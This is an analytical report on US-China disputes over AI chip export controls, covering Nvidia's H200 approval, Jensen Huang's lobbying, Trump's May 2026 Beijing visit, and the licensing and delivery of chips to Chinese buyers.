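At US-China talks on AI safety in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials seem to have linked progress on safety to the removal of the export controls. That account comes from former Biden administration officials, according to both summaries of the South China Morning Post's article. In September 2026 Beijing agreed to a regular AI dialogue and an incident channel, and no similar condition became public.

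The contrast supports Chan's argument, but other things had changed besides China's chip industry. Chinese officials had spent years asking for relief and may have concluded that the demand was only holding up other business. Trump had also granted some of what they wanted, by licensing the H20 and later the H200, without getting anything in return in AI talks. And China conceded very little in the 2026 agreement, only a channel with no published rules about when to use it, so Beijing could hardly have expected the United States to give up its chip controls in exchange.

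Each account also reflects well on the administration of the person who gave it. Officials who served under Biden said they had resisted a Chinese demand, while Greer, a member of Trump's cabinet, said no such demand arose. A Chinese account of either meeting would help in assessing these claims, but the one published for 2026 lists only what the two sides agreed on.

### Washington's unwillingness to bargain

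A simpler explanation is that the Americans had ruled out negotiating over export controls. Greer's "crown jewels" remark reads like a reason for refusing, and American officials had already played down the idea of easing controls in exchange for rare earths. Chinese negotiators who knew this might not have bothered to ask. Jia Qingguo of Peking University told Kok and Lim that China did not expect drastic changes from the summit and was more interested in steadying the relationship.

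This could be a rule about the best chips alone, which fits the narrow version of Greer's statement. It cannot be a general rule against bargaining over security, because the administration had already done that with the affiliates rule eleven months earlier and with chip-design software in July 2025.

Even the narrower rule limits only what Washington will negotiate with Beijing. The president can still loosen the controls by licence at a company's request, as he did with the H20 after Huang's appeal. Greer's statement is strong evidence against Huang and Su having been at the dinner to help close a deal with Xi over advanced chips, but it is not evidence about what they might have asked of Trump.

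### Domestic politics and the threat of retaliation

Paul Triolo, who leads technology policy work at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, agrees with Chan that Beijing is probably satisfied with its industry's progress. He told the South China Morning Post that the relative silence may also reflect politics in both countries. Powerful groups in the United States want stricter controls, while some in China are calling for greater self-reliance. Trump would have faced criticism at home for offering chips to Xi, and Xi would have undercut his own policy by asking for them.

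If Triolo is right that Beijing no longer much wants relief from the export controls, Xi probably did not ask for it in private. If Chan is right that both leaders were worried about audiences at home, they could have discussed chips and kept it quiet. The public record fits either explanation. Kok and Lim give some support to Chan's, since the analysts they consulted thought China was being realistic about how much Trump could concede while Congress was pressing him to be tougher.

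Triolo did not think the dispute was over. He said Chinese officials would regard any new American control as a breach of the Busan truce and respond forcefully by widening their own controls on rare earths and the equipment used to process them. He was referring to proposals such as the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress that would stop allies like Japan and the Netherlands from selling advanced chipmaking machines to China.

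It is hard to say whether a new control would breach the truce. The law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* that the two governments never released a formal joint text, only separate accounts that were generally consistent. Washington can maintain that it promised to suspend particular measures, and Beijing that both sides promised to stop adding new ones. A dispute over chips could therefore start with what Trump and Xi had agreed in Busan.

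China had recently retaliated against a US measure targeting its companies. On 8 June 2026 the United States expanded its list of Chinese companies that it says work with the military. Two weeks later China's commerce ministry imposed export controls on ten American entities, including the rare earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back*. That analysis called the move largely symbolic for China's magnet exports but warned of higher costs and delays for American defence and rare earth projects. The damage was limited, and the truce survived. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported that American officials prepared for a possible Chinese response when they tightened chip restrictions in November.

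The prospect of retaliation may have kept chips out of the September talks. The United States wanted magnets, China wanted a longer truce, and a dispute over chip controls would have put both at risk. Neither Chan nor Triolo gives this as the reason, but it would explain why the two governments said so little about the controls when they still disagreed about them. If so, their silence also depended on the truce, which Bessent and He had extended by only two months.

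## The approval of Nvidia's H200 chip in December 2025

On 8 December 2025, five days after a private meeting with Huang, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 in China. The chip is almost six times as powerful as the H20. Much more is known about this decision than about the dinner, including what Huang wanted, how often he raised it with Trump and why officials agreed. The approval also followed a bigger request that Trump's advisers had blocked, so the two outcomes can be compared.

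### Busan and the Blackwell request

Huang had first wanted to sell a better chip than the H200. In October 2025 he urged Trump to let Nvidia export its Blackwell chips to China, and Trump planned to raise the request with Xi in Busan, according to The Decoder's *Trump advisers block plan to ease Nvidia chip exports to China*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Trump that the sales would threaten national security by strengthening China's AI data centres. Greer and Lutnick also opposed the sales, according to Magzter's *Trump Officials Torpedoed Nvidia's Push to Export AI Chips to China*, which carries the Journal's article.

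The day before meeting Xi, Trump called Nvidia's Blackwell chip "super-duper" and said he might bring it up. On 30 October he told reporters that the two had talked about semiconductors but that "we're not talking about the Blackwell", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Despite expectations, Trump did not discuss Nvidia's Blackwell chip with Xi*. He said he had told Xi that purchases were between China and Nvidia, with the United States as "the arbitrator or the referee". Xinhua's account of the meeting did not mention chips.

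The truce the two presidents reached in Busan postponed the affiliates rule and China's rare earth restrictions but did not loosen the limits on AI chips. Even so, Just Security's *Trump's Chip Strategy Needs Recalibration* argued that the "referee" remark had opened semiconductor policy to negotiation. "Referee" was an odd description of the government, since Nvidia needed its permission for every sale of a controlled chip.

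### The weeks before the decision

By 21 November American officials were discussing the H200 instead, according to Transport Topics' *Trump Reviews Nvidia's Bid to Sell Chips to China*. Three days later Lutnick said that Trump was hearing from "lots of different advisers" and would decide himself.

The White House was also helping Nvidia in Congress. The GAIN AI Act would have made chip companies fill American orders before exporting to China and other countries under US arms embargoes, and its supporters wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that David Sacks, the technology investor who advised Trump on AI, had led an effort to keep it out, and that White House officials were calling senior lawmakers to argue against it. Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's largest customers, supported the act. Lawmakers left it out of the bill, according to Transport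 Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*.

On 3 December, Huang met Trump in Washington to discuss export controls, then went to the Capitol for a closed meeting with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators* (Brown, 2025) quotes him as saying that he supported export controls but that "we can't degrade the chips that we sell to China", because Chinese buyers would not accept them. Senator Mike Rounds called the discussion healthy. His fellow Republican John Kennedy stayed away, saying he did not consider Huang an objective source. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted Huang to testify in public and complained that he was lobbying Republicans in secret.

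In a podcast released the same day, Huang said administration officials were "always available" when he called (Mason, Nellis and Sophia, *Jensen Huang Held White House, Capitol Meetings on Export Controls*, 2025). But after seeing Trump, he told reporters he was unsure whether China would accept the H200 (Bloomberg, *Nvidia's Huang Unsure Whether China Would Accept H200 Chips*, 2025).

### What Trump authorised

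Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could ship H200s to approved customers in China, that the US government would receive 25%, and that Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, were not part of the deal. He said he had informed Xi, who "responded positively", according to Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the details five weeks later in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. Until then, BIS had reviewed applications to export such chips to China under a presumption of denial. It now reviews them case by case if the chip has a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and was already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. The last condition seems to exclude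 new chips designed only for China, such as the cut-down Blackwell that Nvidia had been developing.

The exporter also has to certify that:

- the sale will not delay American customers' orders or divert factory capacity from chips meant for them;
- its total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will be no more than half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States;
- the chips are not for military or weapons use, and no military user or blacklisted company will have remote access to them;
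- the buyer screens its own customers, and the exporter has given BIS a list of intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places;
- an independent American laboratory will test each shipment, if only by sampling, before it leaves the United States.

The eligible buyers are therefore civilian customers in China and Macau that meet these conditions. BIS still presumes it will refuse licences for Chinese companies' data centres in other countries, for re-exports, and for transfers within China, as Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes. An application that meets every condition can still fail, because the State, Energy and Defense departments review it along with Commerce.

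The volume limit leaves room for large sales. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that Nvidia had sold around 2 million H200s in the United States. On that figure, it could send up to 1 million to China. The rule measures processing performance rather than units, but the result is the same for a single model. The Institute for Progress noted that BIS had not explained how it would judge whether a sale diverted chips from American customers.

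The government takes its 25% before the chips go to China. According to Reuters, a White House official said it would be an import tax, payable when the chips arrive from Taiwan for a security review in the United States. Alongside the rule, the administration raised tariffs on semiconductors defined by the same performance thresholds, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An import tariff avoids the most obvious legal objections to the 15% arrangement for the H20, which looked like a tax on exports or a fee for a licence. The tariff might not yield exactly 25% of the Chinese sale price, because customs duties are generally charged on a product's value at import.

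Trump wrote that the same approach would apply to AMD and Intel, and the rule lists AMD's comparable chip, the MI325X, with the H200 as an example of an eligible chip. However, AMD's limit on exports to China depends on its American sales of that model, so it could send only a few to China if it had sold only a few at home.

### Huang's argument for selling

Huang set out his argument at length on the day he met Trump, in a public conversation published as CSIS's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025). He describes AI as a stack of five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Nvidia supplies the chips and much of the software that runs directly on them, including CUDA, the platform for programming them. Developers who write for CUDA cannot easily move their work to another company's chips, and the more they build on it, the more useful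 it becomes to everyone else.

Huang says half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese. He argues that their models and applications will run on an American platform if they can buy Nvidia's chips, and that otherwise they will build a complete Chinese alternative, with Huawei supplying the hardware.

Huang expects China to export that alternative. He cites 5G mobile networks as a precedent. Huawei grew large on a home market of a billion phone users, then sold its equipment to countries across China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. Nvidia would lose its Chinese sales, face a stronger competitor everywhere else and have less money for research. Huang told an audience in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, according to Fortune (2025).

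Lutnick said Huang made essentially the same case to Trump. According to his summary in *Nvidia CEO Reportedly Spoke To Trump* (Gill, 2025), Chinese developers who get used to domestic technology will gain expertise that could eventually challenge American leadership, while those who work on American systems remain partly dependent on them.

Huang accepts that the United States should keep sensitive technology from adversaries and that American companies should get the best chips first. But he thinks export controls have failed to hold China back. He said China's semiconductor industry was doubling every year, compared with growth of 20% to 30% elsewhere.

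### The case against selling

Opponents reply that Huawei cannot fill the gap left by a ban. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) found that the H200 had about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C. Huawei did not plan to match the H200 until the end of 2027. The think tank estimated that China would produce only 1% to 2% as much AI computing power as the United States in 2026.

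This shortage matters because Huang assumes that an American chip takes a sale from Huawei. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, an H200 gives China extra computing power without taking revenue from Huawei. The Institute for Progress estimated that the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026 without exports or smuggling, and 1.2 to 6.7 times as much with unrestricted H200 sales. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) calculated that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could otherwise produce in any year before 2028 or 2029.

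Administration officials, however, concluded that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as a comparable Nvidia system built with Blackwell chips, and that Huawei could make a few million Ascend 910Cs in 2026, according to an anonymous source in Bloomberg's *Trump's Reprieve for Nvidia's H200 Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025). But CloudMatrix uses 384 chips where Nvidia's system uses 72, and Huawei is far from being able to replace Nvidia in quantity. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' analysis, even if Huawei made 2 million AI chips in 2026, they would provide only about 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's output that year. With 4 million chips, the figure would be roughly 8%.

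Bloomberg's source said the policy would give American buyers, who keep access to the better chips, an 18-month lead. Supporters of the sales can cite that lead, but for many purposes it is smaller than it sounds, because a buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. The Institute for Progress estimated that Chinese developers with H200s could match American training supercomputers for about 50% more money. At the time, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters mainly used chips from the H200's generation.

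The military objection is harder to assess. Michael Horowitz says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China* that research shows China's military is actively seeking Nvidia chips. That is evidence of demand, but not of how much an additional H200 would improve any weapon. The rule forbids sales to military users, but Phillips-Robins (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, doubts that Washington can stop chips from changing hands once they are in China. Huang has answered that China already has "more than ample" technology for its national security needs, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*. He may be right about the armed forces, which could probably obtain a limited number of chips whatever the rules. He is less convincing about Chinese industry as a whole,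 since DeepSeek's chief executive and Premier Li Qiang have both said publicly that the chip shortage constrains China's AI development.

The two sides also disagree about whether dependence would last. Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that Beijing buys foreign technology to learn from it and still intends to become self-sufficient. Huang's supporters can point out that a ban removes any chance of keeping Chinese developers on American software, which most of them already use. But dependence requires Beijing to let companies buy the chips. Within days of the announcement, Sacks said "they're rejecting our chips" (Bloomberg, *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says*, 2025). The Council on Foreign Relations' analysis had said China's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic, but that explanation looks less likely now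 that hardly any H200s have reached China.

The evidence available in December 2025 favored the opponents on computing power over the following two or three years. Huang's claim about the longer term is harder to test and could still prove right, since Chinese companies might build a rival platform within a decade even if they could not do so by 2028.

Phillips-Robins thought that the number of chips sold mattered more than the decision to sell them. A couple of hundred thousand would help their buyers but leave the United States with a large lead, and many would replace chips that Chinese companies would otherwise have smuggled in or used remotely. Several million could upend the competition. The January rule implies a limit of about 1 million, which lies between the two, so the effect would depend on how many licences BIS granted.

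### How far lobbying explains the decision

The best evidence that Huang influenced the decision is Lutnick's statement to CNBC on 11 December that Huang and Trump had discussed it "more than a dozen times". The reasons officials gave also closely resembled Huang's. Bloomberg's source said the White House wanted Chinese developers to build on American technology instead of Huawei's. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in the bureau's announcement of the rule that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

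The meeting on 3 December probably mattered less than its date suggests. Officials had already been discussing the H200 for at least twelve days, and Trump said afterwards that Huang knew where he stood on export controls, which implies that Trump already had a position. If Huang persuaded Trump, he probably did so over many conversations.

Huang's influence had limits. When he asked to sell Blackwell chips in October, he had the same access to Trump and much the same argument, but Rubio and other senior officials stopped him. He succeeded in December with the weaker H200, which Reuters' source described as a compromise between selling Blackwell and selling nothing. By asking for Blackwell first, Huang may have made the H200 look moderate, whether or not he intended to.

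He lobbied constantly, so his lobbying also does little to explain the timing of the policy change. Two possible reasons are the choice of a weaker chip and the trade truce. Trump loosened controls on the H20 in July 2025, while he was seeking a deal with China, and on the H200 less than six weeks after making one. Bloomberg wrote in *Trump's Nvidia Shift Hands Xi an Opening on Security Curbs* (2025) that the decision raised questions about how far Trump would go to steady relations with Xi. Trump told Xi about the decision himself, which supports this reading.

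The truce probably made the chip sales easier to approve, because they would have looked reckless when tensions were higher. Trump does not appear to have allowed the sales in exchange for the truce. Phillips-Robins points out that he had secured it without offering any chips, and that allowing the sales six weeks later for nothing in return made little strategic sense.

Revenue is a weaker explanation. The 25% share gave Trump something to show for the decision, and it was larger than the 15% he had settled for in August. But Blackwell chips would presumably have earned the government more, and he did not approve those. He also could not count on the money, because Beijing was telling companies to avoid American chips. He seems to have been willing to allow the sales for other reasons and to have made the share a condition.

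Another possibility is that officials' assessment of Huawei persuaded Trump independently of Huang. That account comes from one anonymous person and presents the decision as a careful response to new facts. The House Select Committee on China (2025) disputed those facts in a letter to Lutnick, citing a report in which Huawei's chief executive said the United States was exaggerating the company's achievements. Huang had been telling officials for months that Huawei was formidable, so he might have influenced even a sincere assessment. Sacks already favoured selling more chips, and people outside the White House cannot tell who convinced whom.

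Huang's lobbying probably contributed to the decision. He kept raising with Trump the option of selling better chips, and he supplied the main argument for it. Without him, Trump might well have kept the H20 as the best American chip allowed for sale to China. But Huang also needed allies inside the administration and a period of calm with Beijing, and he had to settle for less than he had asked for.

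AMD got the same policy change, although none of these accounts describes Su pressing Trump for it. A chip executive can therefore benefit from a competitor's access to the president. Microsoft and Amazon, whose leaders also deal with Trump regularly, supported the GAIN AI Act against the White House but did not prevail. The January rule then gave them part of what they wanted by making protection for American orders a condition of each licence.

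Huang had less influence once officials began writing the licence terms. In early February 2026 Nvidia had not yet agreed to some of the proposed conditions, including customer screening meant to keep the chips from China's military. Lutnick responded that Nvidia "must live with" the terms, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (2026).

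## Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026

By the spring of 2026 Nvidia had the US government's permission to sell the H200 in China, but the Chinese government was not letting Chinese companies buy it. Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May and took Huang with him, though the White House had at first decided not to include him. The trip is the closest comparison with the September dinner because the same two presidents met, Huang attended a state dinner, and neither government announced anything about chips.

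### Why the White House left Huang out

On 7 May, Huang told CNBC that it would be "a privilege" to represent the United States if Trump invited him on the trip, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia CEO Says He Would Join Trump's China Trip If Invited* (2026). An early draft of the White House's list included his name, Semafor reported, but the list that circulated on 11 May did not. The administration signalled that it had dropped him because the formal agenda included aircraft and farm goods but not chips.

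That explanation for leaving Huang out is incomplete, because the White House invited the heads of two other chip companies, Micron and Qualcomm, according to a later Semafor report. Unlike theirs, Nvidia's products were at the centre of the argument over exports. Trump's decision on the H200 had angered Republican critics of China, and bringing Huang to Beijing risked reviving the quarrel. A House committee had recently advanced a bill that would give lawmakers 30 days to review and block sales of important chips to China. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had told CNBC that "Jensen wants us to trust the CCP" and that anybody watching should laugh.

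According to Semafor's sources, Huang had discussed with Trump the unwanted scrutiny his presence might bring, so leaving him out was not simply a snub. One source said that staying away would have prevented "awkward conversations" about chip sales.

The commentator George Chen gives another reason in *From Missing Name to Main Character*. Some of Trump's more hawkish advisers reportedly feared that Beijing would refuse the H200 while Huang was in the delegation, making Trump look weak. Chen's account is second-hand, but the worry was reasonable, since Beijing kept refusing the chip.

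All these reasons depend on people connecting Huang's presence with chip sales. White House staff were thinking about that connection in May, so they probably did not overlook it when they seated him at Xi's table four months later, even if they chose him for other reasons.

### The call and the stop in Alaska

On Tuesday 12 May, Trump saw reports that Huang was not coming and called him, a person familiar with the events told Semafor. Huang flew to Alaska and boarded Air Force One when it stopped in Anchorage to refuel. Invezz's *Nvidia CEO joins Trump's China trip after late invitation from White House* (2026) quotes a White House spokesman as saying only that the schedule had changed and it had worked out for Huang to come. Davies's *Trump called Nvidia's Jensen Huang to join China summit at last minute* says that Trump disputed the press reports about the invitation in a social media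 post. In the same post, he promised to ask Xi to "open up" China so that the executives could "work their magic".

If Semafor's source is right, Huang was on the plane because of press coverage. Nobody has reported that the agenda changed between Monday and Tuesday. Trump overruled a cautious plan with one phone call, which shows how close he and Huang were. But the call is poor evidence that Trump wanted to negotiate about chips, and it better fits the idea that he wanted the best-known American executives around him.

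In November 2026, Senate Democrats questioned the late invitation to Huang, according to The Korea Daily's *Jensen Huang — Democrats Target Trump Over Nvidia CEO's China Trip* (2026). By then newspapers had reported that American officials suspected Chinese intelligence of targeting Huang through an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia's chips. Beijing denies the allegation. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Elizabeth Warren and Chris Coons asked three officials to preserve their records on Nvidia's exports to China. Nvidia announced on 12 November that Huang would step down as chief executive, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump heads to China amid Nvidia scandal* (2026). The allegation may affect how people judge the decision to take him to Beijing, but it is not evidence of anything he said or obtained there.

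### The chip executives in the delegation

*Who was on Trump's plane to China?*, by Chapman (2026) of the Associated Press, lists 17 executives. Besides Huang, three came from the chip industry or its suppliers: Sanjay Mehrotra of Micron, Cristiano Amon of Qualcomm and Jim Anderson of Coherent, which makes lasers and optical components.

Nobody from AMD was on the list, and no published account mentions an invitation to Su or anyone else at the company. Their absence does not prove that the White House never invited them, since the head of Cisco was invited but declined because of an earnings release.

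Su went to Beijing on her own a few days later and met Vice Premier He Lifeng. Chinese officials announced that meeting and held no comparable senior-level one for Huang, according to Malay Mail's *AMD's Su and Nvidia's Huang approach China market differently* (2026). The newspaper found this striking because Huang had argued much more loudly than Su against the American controls. Su evidently did not need a seat on Air Force One to get a hearing in Beijing. Still, her meeting was mostly a courtesy. The vice premier told her that Beijing welcomed companies such as AMD, which is much weaker than telling Chinese companies to buy its AI chips.

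### The meeting with Xi and the state dinner

Huang probably had a chance to speak in front of Xi. Chen, Lawder and colleagues reported for Reuters that, according to Greer, "15 to 17" American chief executives attended Thursday's meeting between the two presidents and spoke about their companies' issues. The whole delegation included 17 executives, so nearly all of them must have been there. Nobody has published what Huang said, but this was a more direct opportunity than any known from the September dinner, where he sat four places from Xi.

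That evening Huang attended Xi's state dinner. Zhang's *Top Chinese, US Execs Meet at State Dinner as Trump Visits China* identified many of the Chinese guests from television footage and from reporters at the venue. They included Liang Rubo of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Yang Yuanqing of the computer maker Lenovo. Both companies mattered to Nvidia because Washington had approved ByteDance to buy the H200 and Lenovo to distribute it. The White House guest list in September included no Chinese companies.

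Huang did not sit with either of them. His tablemates included the heads of Hisense (electronics), Lens Technology (display glass), Wanxiang (car parts) and Fuyao (car windows). Elsewhere, the hosts seated people from the same industry together. Kelly Ortberg of Boeing and Larry Culp of GE Aerospace shared a table with the chairmen of China National Aviation Holding and the aircraft manufacturer COMAC. As he left Beijing, Trump announced a Chinese order for 200 Boeing aircraft with GE engines. Nothing in the seating plan suggests that Xi's government wanted to help Nvidia find customers, though seating is weak evidence of policy.

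### What Greer and Trump said about chips

Greer told Bloomberg TV that chip export controls were "not a major topic of discussion at the bilateral meeting", then said more firmly that "we did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting". He called any purchase of the H200 a "sovereign decision" for China. World Trade Scanner's *China Holds Back Nvidia AI Chip Purchases Despite Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) carries a longer version of the interview, in which he added that the chips could help China in the long run but the Chinese would "just have to make their decision on that".

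Trump gave a different account on the flight home, according to Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026). A reporter asked whether advanced chips such as the H200 had come up. Trump began with "It didn't come up," then praised Huang, said that China needed the H200, and concluded "so yeah, it came up". He said the Chinese had chosen not to buy it because they wanted to develop their own, but added, without specifying what, that "I think something could happen on that".

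The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Bloomberg Government published Greer's statement (*Greer*, 2026) at 8:13 a.m. Beijing time on Friday, 15 May (12:13 a.m. UTC), so he was describing Thursday's meeting. Trump and Xi met again on Friday and had lunch at Zhongnanhai, the Chinese leadership compound, before Trump spoke to reporters. They could have discussed the H200 then.

Greer and Trump were also talking about different things. Greer said nobody had discussed American export controls on Thursday, while Trump was talking about China's refusal to buy a chip that Washington already allowed. Most likely, somebody, possibly Huang, mentioned the H200, but the two governments did not negotiate over it. Trump's answer is weak evidence even for this, because he contradicted himself within a few sentences.

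### When Washington cleared the buyers

On 14 May, the day Trump first met Xi in Beijing, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200. The full report, carried in Aaj News' *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026), cites three people familiar with the matter. The approved buyers included Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and, according to The Star's *US clears chip sales to 10 China firms as Nvidia eyes breakthrough* (2026), the online retailer JD.com. Lenovo and the electronics manufacturer Foxconn were among a handful of approved distributors. Each customer could buy up to 75,000 chips, so ten customers could buy 750,000 in total, within the limit of roughly 1 million implied by the January rule. At the time of the report, Nvidia had not delivered any of the chips.

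Reuters did not date the clearances, and other publications gave different dates. The Next Web's *Chip export controls were not a major topic in Beijing* placed them "shortly after Trump met Xi on Thursday" and attributed this to Reuters. The same outlet's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* had described the licences as already in place when Trump added Huang to the trip. A week after the summit, MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026) said only that the bureau had cleared the sales "recently".

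Earlier statements show that at least some of the licences were much older. On 17 March Huang told reporters that "we've been licensed for many customers in China for H200" and that Nvidia had received orders and was restarting production, according to Axios' *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China* (2026). On 22 April Lutnick testified to a Senate subcommittee that his department had licensed exports of the chip but that the Chinese government had not allowed the sales, according to a letter in the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senator Coons investigates Commerce Secretary Lutnick's statements on Nvidia H200 chip exports* (2026).

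Coons thought that Lutnick had contradicted Huang, who had said in March that Nvidia had the necessary approvals from both governments. Huang and Lutnick may both have been right when they spoke, since Beijing could have been willing in March and unwilling by April. One of Reuters' sources said that Chinese companies had pulled back after guidance from Beijing, partly because of a change on the American side that the source could not identify. Huang and Lutnick agreed that Washington had issued licences.

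The Reuters report also makes it very unlikely that officials granted the clearances after the summit meeting. It describes companies that had approval, began arranging purchases and then withdrew, which could not have happened in the few hours between Trump's meeting with Xi and the article's publication. The Next Web probably mistook the day Reuters revealed the clearances for the day officials granted them.

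The evidence indicates that Washington had licensed many buyers by 17 March and about ten by 14 May, but it does not give the date of each licence. Commerce might have approved a few of the ten between late April and mid-May. Neither Huang nor Lutnick named the licensed customers, and on 5 May Coons was still asking how many chips the department had licensed and how many more it planned to license.

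### Whether Huang's presence helped

The chronology does not fit The Next Web's argument that the clearances were "unlikely to have happened" without Huang's line of argument inside the room. Huang joined the trip on 12 May, eight weeks after he had announced licences for many customers. His presence could have secured one of the ten clearances only if Commerce had issued it in the two days before Reuters published its story, and no source reports that it did.

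Huang's earlier lobbying probably contributed to Trump's decision in December, without which none of these licences would exist. By May, though, Nvidia lacked Beijing's permission, and the most Huang could hope for from the trip was to change Xi's mind.

He does not seem to have succeeded. When Nvidia next reported results, on 20 May, its outlook assumed no revenue from AI chips for Chinese data centres. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China*, Kress, the finance chief, told investors that Nvidia had licences but had "yet to generate any revenue" from them, and did not know whether China would allow any imports. Hardly any H200s had reached China by September.

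Reuters' sources described obstacles that a chief executive could not have removed at a dinner. Beijing worried that imports would weaken China's own chipmakers. The State Council, China's cabinet, had issued two regulations on supply chain security, and officials across the government were looking for foreign dependencies to eliminate. They also worried that the chips could be tampered with during the stop in the United States that the 25% payment required. Trump had negotiated that payment himself, so he could have done something about this last concern, but nobody has reported that he offered to.

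Some American critics nonetheless saw the trip as more proof of Huang's influence. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told Reuters that Trump "keeps getting convinced to put Nvidia's interest ahead of America's". That is a fair description of what Trump did in December. In May he gave Huang a seat on the plane, but there is no sign that he changed any American rule for Huang.

### How analysts read the silence

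In CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, Lauryn Williams and Kuhu Badgi express surprise that chips received so little attention, given Huang's presence and the prominent dispute over the H200. They note that many people had expected AI and semiconductors to be a priority. They conclude that it is hard to make progress on technology policy at leader-level meetings that favour optics over substance, and on their view Huang's presence was part of those optics.

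Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, had read the original guest list differently. He told Bloomberg that leaving Huang out signalled that American chip companies had little to discuss with the Chinese government. Huang then joined the trip, but the lack of results suggests that Fedasiuk was largely right about Nvidia.

For *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, asked several specialists about the summit. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described a disagreement between China's leading AI companies, which wanted the H200, especially for work that domestic chips could not do, and security officials, who would tolerate American chips only as a stopgap. She proposed watching how many chips arrived and what buyers used them for, to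 see which side was winning. Aidan Powers-Riggs of CSIS noted that buying Nvidia's chips, which come from Taiwan, would deepen China's dependence on an island it claims as its own.

Paul Triolo was more concerned about the truce. He thought the summit's main purpose was to reaffirm the Busan promise not to escalate, and that this did not appear to have happened. When a reporter asked about extending the truce, Greer answered, "We'll see about that." Triolo wrote that if the question slipped to September, there were probably serious disagreements within both governments over the terms.

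Lee's explanation fits the evidence on Nvidia best. Williams and Badgi explain persuasively why a short summit produced no agreement on export controls, but the H200 sales did not need one. Washington had already licensed them, and Xi's government could have let them proceed without negotiation.

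## Nvidia's sales to China by September 2026

By the time Huang attended the White House dinner for Xi, Beijing had begun allowing imports of Nvidia's H200 chip, but only in small numbers. ByteDance and Tencent had reportedly received about 10,000 each over the summer. Washington had cleared roughly ten companies to buy between 750,000 and 1 million in total, depending on which report of the limits is right. Nvidia could therefore gain billions of dollars if Beijing relaxed its restrictions, though the company's revenue had more than doubled in a year with almost no contribution from sales to China.

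### From licence to order

An H200 sale needs approval from both the US and Chinese governments. For ByteDance to buy the chips, for example, BIS must first license the export, up to a maximum quantity. ByteDance can then place an order, but China's National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, must approve that purchase, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. The chips go from Taiwan to the United States for testing and the 25% payment, then to China, where customs officers can still hold them.

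The US issued licences fairly quickly. The Korean news site iNews24 (2026) dates the first limited licences to February, a month before Huang confirmed them in public. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com were among the approved buyers. In mid-July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that the group of licensed buyers was growing, although other reports still put it at about ten.

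Reports also differ on how many chips each company may buy. Reports in May, such as The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*, put the limit at 75,000. By August the Financial Times put it at 100,000. BIS may have raised the limit in between, or one set of sources may have been mistaken.

### Whether any chips had arrived

The published statements about deliveries seem to contradict each other, but most of them are compatible once they are put in order of date.

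According to Guancha, Lutnick told senators on 22 April that China had bought no H200s because it wanted to keep investment focused on its own industry. Huang had reported orders in March, but Beijing had evidently not let companies complete them, and Nvidia had delivered none by mid-May.

Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July that "very few shipments" to mainland China and Hong Kong had taken place under licences for the H200 and equivalent chips, and called the quantity "trivial". *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) described these as the first deliveries since Trump allowed the sales.

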